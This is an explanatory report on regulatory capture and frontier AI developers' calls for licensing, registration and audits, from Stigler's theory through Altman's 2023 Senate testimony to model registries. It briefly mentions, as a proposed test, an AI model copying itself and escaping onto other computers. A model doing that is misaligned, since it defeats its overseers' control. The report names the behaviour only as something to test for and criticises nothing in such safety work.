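# Regulatory capture and frontier AI developers' calls for licensing, registration and third-party audits

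## What regulatory capture is, and what the developers have asked for

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry deliberately steers the regulation that governs it away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks. Since 2023 it has also featured in the debate about artificial intelligence, because the companies that lawmakers want to regulate have themselves asked for regulation. These frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, have asked governments to license, register, test and audit such models. The best-known request came in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a federal licensing scheme in testimony to the US Senate.

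Critics think the developers want protection from competitors. Supporters answer that the risks are real and that the rules would apply almost only to the companies asking for them. Few on either side are disinterested, and many are investors, rivals of the developers, or think tanks with settled views on regulation.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

The modern argument starts in 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He treated rules that really hurt an industry as exceptions. Until then, many people had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures.

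Stigler's reasoning begins with the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold down substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share. In his example, oil import quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split that cash with every newcomer.

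Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also ran a statistical test on trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want the limits low. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Protecting bad roads is a legitimate reason to restrict heavy trucks, so even in Stigler's own test the limits reflected both public and private interests.

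Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quota in a direct and informed vote. But nobody can hold a referendum on every such question, so voters leave wide discretion to representatives, whom an organised industry can influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Dickinson, a law professor, would rather have courts apply general law than have legislatures write new statutes for each technology. Because a few large companies gain a great deal from a badly made rule and everybody else loses a little, he expects those companies to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them.

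Stigler's article has been influential, but it was not especially careful. It never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and an essay in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses. A more damaging objection is to Stigler's advice that scholars infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) respond with the economist Roger Noll's remark that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost certainly find them.

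### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal rules and hoped to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that a few feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, since a flat ban is easy to administer.

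Yandle's theory was meant to explain why some rules pass and last, and it does not depend on whether the Baptists are right about drink. He later described it, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, as "perhaps novel but crude". It fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because the same company, or the same person, can make the moral argument and have the commercial interest. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, which attacks government approval of AI models. Its author accepts that Altman is sincere about the risks, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than a start-up can.

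A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the FTC, gave the standard explanation. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing takes large financial reserves, and the company may never recover its losses. When rivals' costs rise instead, they cut output, and the company can raise its price or its market share at once, even if no rival leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the large firm.

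Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sells what remains of demand after the fringe has supplied its part:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the dominant firm's output, D is total demand at price p, S is what the fringe supplies, and a is the strength of the cost-raising strategy. When a goes up, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell the same x for more. The strategy pays if, at unchanged output, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost:

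Δp > ΔAC

The price rises most when customers find it hard to do without the product. If they stop buying at the slightest increase, the strategy fails. Salop and Scheffman allow that consumers may end up better off, even at a higher price, when the strategy also increases demand, as a safety standard might if it made people trust the product.

Salop and Scheffman's model needs one adjustment to fit AI. They worked with variable costs, as *Raising rivals' fixed costs* notes, whereas much of the cost of a licence or an audit is fixed, because the developer pays it per model or per year, however many customers it serves. A fixed cost has little effect on the price an existing rival charges, but it harms competition by driving small firms out or deterring new ones from starting. That makes it an entry barrier, a cost that an entrant must bear and that makes it harder to compete with incumbents,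 the companies already in the market.

### Capture through information

A company can also gain influence because it knows more than the regulator. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this works in American rule-making, with pollution rules as its main example. The law requires an agency to consider everything people submit, so a well-funded company can keep sending letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions for as long as the process lasts. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and public interest groups drop out because they lack the resources to read it all. The company can then gain influence by outlasting them, without having to convince anyone.

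Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and when nobody is trying to manipulate the process. If capture is defined as requiring intent, the unintended version is a procedural fault rather than capture, though it may harm the public just as much.

AI seems prone to this problem because a developer holds the model and the results of its own tests, and employs many of the people able to interpret them. A commentary on the website of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate and end up with guardrails that "double as moats". Even if that is true, dependence on a company's information does not establish capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's volume, draws on work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty to argue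 that regulators who pursue the public interest in a complicated field may still have to rely on what industry tells them, and that the outcome can be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

This report uses Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which has two requirements. First, regulation must move away from the public interest, so anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest is and defend that answer. Second, the industry must have intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough, because the benefit may be a coincidence, the result of a mistake, or a side effect of a good rule. Carpenter and Moss admit that this high standard of proof will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error.

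Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. In a slightly simplified version of their formula, the public's net gain from a rule is B − K − L, where B is the rule's benefit to society, K is its cost, and L is the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak if the total is above zero, because the public still gains from the rule, though less than it should. Capture is strong if the total is below zero, and the public would then be better off if the government repealed the rule or started again. For a hypothetical rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 40, a loss of 30 from capture would leave the public 30 ahead, while a loss of 70 would leave it 10 behind. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

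A critic who shows that an AI developer shaped a licensing law to suit itself has given a reason to change the law. To show that there should be no law, the critic must also show that the damage outweighs the law's benefits and that amending the law would not fix the problem.

The airlines and truckers Stigler described wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which an industry weakens or prevents rules. One method is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Moss and Carpenter believe that corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the other kind. Rules on health, safety and the environment apply across industries, and most companies simply want them to cost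 less. Companies also find it easier to agree on lighter rules, which save them all money, than on barriers that would hurt some of them.

Corrosive capture can occur without an industry openly opposing regulation. In 1892 a railway president was considering whether to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had put the railways under a federal commission. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised him to leave the act alone. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would protect the railways from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

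A developer that asks for regulation can be suspected of two opposite motives. It may want rules heavy enough to exclude rivals, or it may want light rules now to avoid heavy ones later. People often voice both suspicions together, but they imply different behavior. A developer that wants to keep rivals out would push for strict duties and resist exemptions for small companies. One that wants weak rules would praise regulation in general but try to soften or defeat the binding text. Some rules would serve both purposes, such as a federal law that displaces stricter state laws and is cheap for a large company to follow but burdensome for a small one.

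### Four kinds of rule

Requests for "regulation" differ greatly in how they would affect a competitor. Licensing forbids a company from building or releasing a model without first getting a government's permission. Registration requires a developer to tell the government that it or its model exists and to file specified facts, but not to get permission. In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government checks the developer's models or safety practices. A use restriction bars particular uses or users of a model, whoever built it.

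| Rule | What it forbids | What it costs the developer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Building or releasing a model without permission | Evidence for the application, and lost sales while the agency decides | Whatever the agency asks for; the public may learn only the decision |
| Registration | Operating without notice to the government | Staff time to file and update | That the developer or model exists, and the facts that the law lists |
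| Third-party audit | Nothing by itself, though a law can make release depend on it | Fees, staff time and the exposure of trade secrets to outsiders | Whether the developer's practice matches its claims |
| Use restriction | Certain uses, or certain users | Lost customers, and the work of watching for breaches | Little about the model, something about who uses it and for what |

Licensing has the greatest power to exclude, because an agency can refuse or delay a licence, and it is also the hardest to set up. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI. A policy brief on the same work, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), warns that licensing would require a dedicated agency, criteria for licence holders and standards for pre-release tests, all of which would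 take months if not years. At worst, according to the brief, a licensing scheme would burden developers with few resources the most, hinder useful safety research and concentrate the market in a few rich companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) singles out model licensing as a proposal open to constitutional challenge in the United States, although it concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation.

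Registration excludes hardly anyone if the form is short, and its value lies in the information it reveals. The AI Disclosures Project (2025), which campaigns for disclosure requirements, uses as its model the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those filings disclose private company information in a form that others can check, and auditors, banks and journalists all use them. A register that only officials can read would do much less, and a developer might offer this kind of light rule in place of a heavier one.

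Audits fall somewhere in between, depending on the consequences attached to them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states that certification and continuous audit carry high fixed costs and so raise barriers to entry, but it makes the point in passing and provides no measurements. It also notes that AI has no widely adopted technical standards for certification. Without agreed standards, an audit may be expensive and still give the public little information. The Stanford brief raises many of the same concerns about audits, registration and disclosure as it does about licensing.

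Use restrictions leave most developers free to build what they like. They burden those who sell to the barred users and those who cannot tell who their users are, such as developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### Two sums with invented numbers

Critics of licensing often say that compliance costs hurt small companies most. If a rule cost every developer $5 million a year in tests, paperwork and auditors' fees, a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 25 percent of its revenue on compliance. A large developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent.

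The arithmetic is right, but revenue is not always the best measure. A start-up that sets out to train a frontier model relies on investors' money and has to buy computing power before it earns anything. If one training run costs $500 million, the rule adds 1 percent to the bill and will rarely decide whether the company exists. If the law applies only above a certain company size or amount of computing used in training, the start-up with $20 million in revenue pays nothing. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that reach small companies. Delay is a separate danger, because an incumbent that has to wait six months for a licence can keep selling its previous model, while a start-up may run out of money.

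A second sum asks when an incumbent would find such a rule worth having for commercial reasons alone. Let C be what the rule costs the incumbent, and q the chance that the rule stops an entrant who would otherwise have come in. Let s be the share of the incumbent's profit that the entrant would have taken, and P that profit, over the same period as the cost. The rule pays for itself when

q × s × P > C

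Suppose that C is $50 million, s is 10 percent and P is $2 billion. The entrant would have taken $200 million, so the rule pays off only if it has more than a 25 percent chance of stopping the entrant. Few paperwork requirements could have that much chance of stopping a well-funded rival. If P is $20 billion instead, the entrant would have taken $2 billion, and a chance of just over 2.5 percent is enough. A rule therefore needs less chance of excluding a rival to pay off in a more profitable market. For a developer that still runs at a loss, P must be the profit it hopes to make later, which makes the calculation far more speculative.

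A similar calculation applies if a company wants weak rules. If a light rule would cost the company C, a heavy one would cost H, and accepting the light rule lowers the chance of the heavy one by r, then accepting it pays when r × H > C. With C at $50 million and H at $1 billion, r must be more than 5 percentage points. The same rule, at the same cost, can therefore benefit a company for either reason. Both calculations depend on a number that nobody can observe, q or r, and a critic who relies on one has to argue for that number. Even then, showing that a company had something to gain does not establish that it acted for that reason.

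### Motive, design and effect

Much of the disagreement over the developers' requests comes from confusing three questions: why a company supports a rule, how lawmakers have designed it, and what it does once it is in force. The evidence for a company's motive is what it did when it had to choose between its argument and its interest. The evidence for design is in the rule's text, which sets out who has to comply, who is exempt, who decides, and what the public gets to see. Effects take longer to establish, because someone has to measure whether new entrants disappeared and whether the danger fell.

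Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The bootleggers' greed has no bearing on whether the Sunday closing laws reduced drinking. American drug approval is a closer parallel to AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who notes that the duty to prove new drugs safe and effective suits large established firms much better than small innovators. He says the same of the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. Yet he accepts that rules of this kind may do more good than harm overall. Knowing only that big drug companies can live with the rules is very little help in judging whether patients should want them.

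One also cannot infer a regulator's motive from the effects of its decision. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. The established stations benefited, and the decision became a classic example of capture. But when David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record, they found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

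Good intentions are not a reliable guide either. A developer that sincerely fears its own technology could still ask for a licensing agency that takes years to set up and then imposes requirements that shut out independent researchers who might have made the technology safer.

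## OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license powerful models

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that governments would have to step in to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful AI models. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies. No small developer testified, though the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists a letter from Stability AI, which published open-weight models.

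### What Altman asked for

Altman described his proposal in several ways that day, some stronger than others. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, with incentives to comply. His opening remarks, which Hendrix (2023) published the same day in *Transcript*, mentioned licensing and testing but not registration, which is much milder than licensing.

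Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". He said he would create a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He would base safety standards on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and require models to pass before release. He would also have independent experts audit models against the standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

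Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should require a license. Altman thought a compute threshold, based on the amount of computing used to build a model, would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. A compute threshold has the advantage that developers know before training whether the rule applies, while a capability threshold may leave them unsure until the model exists.

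Altman said repeatedly that he did not want to slow down start-ups, open-source projects or independent researchers. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and he warned of burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He did not propose exempting small developers completely, because he thought a smaller model could still cause great harm.

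He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and that existing models did not require it. A scheme limited in this way might have placed no burden on OpenAI for some time, but it would have done equally little to hold back its existing rivals.

### The reaction in the room

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever having come to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Lindsey Graham, the keenest on licences, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without permission. Altman agreed that the licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business.

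Others doubted that an agency would work. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting injured people sue the developers instead. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, favoured action but warned that the companies' scientists would outmatch any agency that lacked its own money and expertise. Kennedy asked Altman whether he was qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman said he loved his current job, and offered to send the senator the names of qualified people. The exchange was friendly, but it shows how soon a legislature may turn to the regulated company for help in choosing the regulator.

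Marcus supported an agency and wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. He was also the witness who raised regulatory capture, saying that the government might appear to act while the burden of the rules merely kept "the little players" out. Yet he vouched for Altman's sincerity, which he said was more apparent when sitting next to him than it could be on television.

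Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. She told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she said some tools might need a licence and later accepted that a specialised agency was conceivable. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so a licence for frontier models offered it no obvious advantage over OpenAI. Rules on use would have fallen partly on its customers.

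Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman said it was, but that it also had benefits, because a government would have fewer developers to watch closely. This matters to a regulator, but a company that wanted fewer competitors would also say it. Altman told the committee that he held no equity in OpenAI. This weakens the case that he sought personal gain, but OpenAI had investors, including Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment that January.

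### Licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described in much more detail how licensing might work. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, including four who listed OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and research centres. According to a note in the paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim.

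"Frontier AI Regulation" presents licensing as the strictest of several options. A government could start with voluntary certification, or require companies to meet safety standards and fine those that did not. A licence would let the government check that a company meets the standards beforehand, rather than fine it after a breach. The government could require a licence before a company widely deploys a model, much as drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, or before the company develops the model at all.

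The case for a development licence is that a model can do harm before its official release, because thieves may steal it and developers use it internally and let small groups of outsiders try it. To get one, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before a new training run. Precedents cited for this licence include experimental aircraft, which need special certification in the United States before testing, and dangerous biological agents, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

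Anderljung and colleagues attached conditions to licensing that were often missing from the public debate. They considered it justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also admitted that methods for testing for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage. This is a serious limitation, because an agency without a reliable test has no good basis for granting or refusing a licence.

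The paper treats capture mainly as a problem of officials knowing less than the companies. It calls for the government to recruit specialists, and suggests that it consult many interest groups, rotate officials between posts and make them wait before they take jobs in the industry. The paper adds that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert, and that those who design it should actively work against this. It suggests subsidies for smaller organisations, but does not estimate what a licence would cost or how large the subsidy would need to be. It also does not discuss whether companies like those that employ some of its authors might want the barrier to entry.

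### The case against

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, published his objection to the licensing proposal the day after Altman testified. He begins with the familiar point that a licence deters entry, and adds that incumbents would have helped write the criteria.

According to Gans, a start-up that succeeds anyway can either go through licensing or sell itself to a company that already has a licence. Because licensing is slow and uncertain, selling looks attractive even at a low price. He expects the result to resemble the drug industry, where small biotechnology firms make discoveries and large companies take them through the FDA. Start-ups would still exist, but they would sell to the incumbents instead of replacing them.

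Gans gives no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose a start-up's model would be worth $1 billion with a licence, that applying costs $100 million including the delay, and that the chance of approval is 60 percent. Going it alone is then worth

0.6 × $1 billion − $100 million = $500 million

If an incumbent could release the same model immediately under its existing licence, the model would be worth $1 billion to it. Any price between $500 million and $1 billion would leave both sides better off, and the start-up would no longer have a reason to hold out for the full amount.

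The discount depends largely on whether the government licenses companies or models. If every model needs its own licence, the incumbent has to apply too, and if it faces the same odds and cost, the model is worth only $500 million to either of them. Some discount would remain, because an experienced applicant is likely to have better odds. For example, the FDA approves medicines one at a time, and biotechnology firms still sell themselves to large companies.

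AI start-ups have also given up their independence without licensing requirements. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and Google rehired Character.AI's founders, in deals that included rights to the start-ups' technology. The cost of computing already pushes small developers towards large ones. A licensing requirement could add to that pressure, but nobody has measured by how much.

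Tom Wheeler, who wrote Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In his experience, licensing protected the licence holders. Broadcasters had accepted duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop them. Exclusive use of the airwaves gave licence holders economic power, which they turned into political power. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. Their interests in licensing conflicted, since Microsoft's president had also called for it while Meta was giving models away.

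Wheeler also thought licensing was impractical because open-weight models were free to download. He compared their users to pirate radio operators, one of whom the commission had found broadcasting from a Brooklyn attic with an ordinary laptop and a cheap transmitter. But this weakens his other argument, because the more easily people can do without licensed models, the less a licence restricts competition. The comparison with spectrum is also imperfect. The government has to limit the number of broadcasting licences because stations using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. It has no such reason to limit the number of AI developers.

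Wheeler wanted a new agency and enforceable standards, and called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would apply the standards to every AI provider, large or small. This removes the advantage a licence gives its holder, but it could burden small companies more than Altman's threshold would.

The best-known critics had money or professional commitments at stake:

- Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), borrowed Yandle's bootleggers to describe executives who wanted a government-protected cartel. His venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups that a licence might burden. It had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, so it stood to gain something if he was right.
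- Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Ng had helped found Google's main AI research group and by then ran a fund that builds AI start-ups.
- Yann LeCun accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, whose strategy was to release its models openly.

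Having a stake in the outcome does not make either the critics or Altman wrong. But the critics' argument about motive relied largely on who would gain, which is not the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

### Exemptions, and the cost of waiting

The main reply to the critics is that a high licensing threshold exempts nearly everyone they want to protect. Altman also told the committee that few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. If most companies already lack the capital to enter, a licensing requirement would exclude fewer additional ones.

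This reply is weaker for the few start-ups that aim for the frontier, and they are the ones most likely to threaten an incumbent. It also depends on the threshold staying high. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers four companies one year may cover 40 a few years later unless somebody raises it. Altman acknowledged that the threshold might move down as well as up.

Supporters of licensing also object to waiting until someone suffers harm. Gans would rather have developers register and then pay for actual damage, and Hawley's proposal for lawsuits would also hold them liable after the fact. Marcus answered Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as when a foreign actor spreads misinformation in bulk. A developer also cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters.

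Some releases also can't be undone. Anderljung and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted its parameters on several websites. LLaMA caused no great harm, but if it had been dangerous, a court could have fined Meta but not recovered the copies. This is a good argument for checking a model before release, if the check can detect the danger. Given the tests available in 2023, a licensing agency would certainly have caused delays, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented harm.

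### Evidence on entry from airlines and data protection

No country had licensed frontier models in 2023, so evidence about how licensing affects market entry has to come from other industries. The extreme case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler had criticised for admitting no new trunk airlines. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy investigated the Board in the mid-1970s and counted 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974, none of which the Board granted. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need its permission and charged far less than the regulated airlines on routes of similar length.

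The Board's record shows that an agency with power over entry can use it to close an industry for decades. But unlike the licence Altman proposed, the Board's required an applicant to prove that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Congress abolished the Board's control over entry in 1978 but kept the safety rules, which were separate, and new airlines soon appeared. A safety licence can therefore coexist with competition. An AI agency would come to resemble the Board if it could consider whether the market needed another developer, or if incumbents had a right to object to an application.

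The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides better measurements. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

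In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and find that half as many new apps entered in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimate that consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy. It also relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, because the store serves the whole world and so has no clean group of unaffected apps.

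Neither study applies directly to licensing. The GDPR required no prior permission, and it covered very small businesses, which Altman's threshold would have exempted. A modest legal cost can stop an app that cost a few thousand dollars to make, but not a frontier training run. The study of app entry is therefore more relevant to Wheeler's plan to regulate every provider than to a licence for a handful of developers. The finding on vendors may apply better to licensing. The websites dropped small suppliers because they feared liability themselves, and a bank or hospital might likewise prefer a licensed AI developer to an unlicensed one, even for work that required no licence.

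### OpenAI in Brussels, and in Washington two years later

While Altman was asking Congress for licences, the EU was writing a binding law, the AI Act. In June 2023 TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents obtained from the European Commission. They included a paper OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict duties. It wrote that GPT-3 was not high risk in itself, though people might use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their output could pass for human work, and argued that requiring labels on such output was enough.

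The text of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high risk, though it gave developers of large ones some separate duties. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said it had no plans to leave.

The two positions can be reconciled, though critics took them as proof of hypocrisy. Altman had told the Senate that existing models did not need a licence, and OpenAI resisted strict duties on such models in Brussels. IBM's argument for regulating uses rather than technology was also close to what OpenAI had told the Commission. Still, OpenAI supported strict rules when they were hypothetical and sought lighter ones when legislators were considering an actual text. A company that wants weak rules would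 be expected to do this. It fits poorly with a plan to shut out rivals, since heavy duties on all general-purpose models would have hurt smaller developers more.

OpenAI's position in 2025 is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 testimony. In March 2025 it asked the White House for preemption of state AI laws, complaining of hundreds of state bills. In return, developers would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on testing and security. On 8 May Altman testified at another Senate hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In his prepared testimony, he stressed the need for American-led AI to prevail over an authoritarian version, and for more chips, energy and supercomputers, according to Fortune (2025). When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked about requiring government approval in advance, as he said Europe did, Altman called the idea "disastrous".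 Tech Policy Press described the executives' hands-off message at the hearing as a notable shift for Altman and some of the others.

In two years, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone from proposing prior approval to rejecting it. Anyone who believes that OpenAI wanted licensing as a barrier to entry has to explain why it dropped the idea while competition was growing. One explanation is that licensing was never likely to pass, and that asking for it earned OpenAI goodwill at little risk. Another is that Altman meant it in 2023 and changed his mind, or just his public position, when Chinese developers caught up and a new administration made clear that it disliked regulation. The public record is not enough to tell which is right, and OpenAI changed its position again in 2026, when it asked for mandatory federal rules.

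## Registering large models: from a proposed national registry to New York's RAISE Act

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023. Registration, the milder half of his written proposal, has advanced further, and New York will require it from January 2027. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published eight weeks after the Senate hearing, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made an early proposal that governments keep a list of these models. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, ran the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the proposal. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

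### The registry proposal

Governments knew only what AI developers chose to disclose, and each developer could only guess what its rivals were building. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to file a description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, while keeping the model and the data files to themselves. They would have set the threshold for registration near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so very few models would have had to be registered at first.

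Only officials would see the filings. The EU's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database, but Hadfield and colleagues thought some commercial secrecy encourages innovation. Confidential filings, however, would lose the outside checks that make companies' public filings useful.

They wanted registration before licensing because nobody yet knew what the models could do, which made it hard to decide what a licence should require. Running a register would also give the government a staff that understood the technology. They left open the option of licensing, and called registration a foundational step towards it for uses such as managing the power grid.

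The proposed registry was stronger than the word "registration" suggests. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, so customers would ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed deceptive or inadequate information could be removed from the register, and nobody could then lawfully use its model. This is close to the power to revoke a licence, except that the agency could remove a model for a bad filing but not for being dangerous. The extent of this power would depend largely on how the law defined "inadequate".

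Hadfield and colleagues also expected that a duty to register would expose developers who tried to avoid it. That works only if officials can learn of an unregistered model another way, for example from a cloud company or a customer. In 2024, *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, set out a fuller version of the proposal, in which developers would report a model before releasing it to the public.

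### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first American duty of this kind. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations performed in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, because Congress had not passed a more suitable one.

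In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That averages about 333 hours a year per company, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend roughly $67,000 a year.

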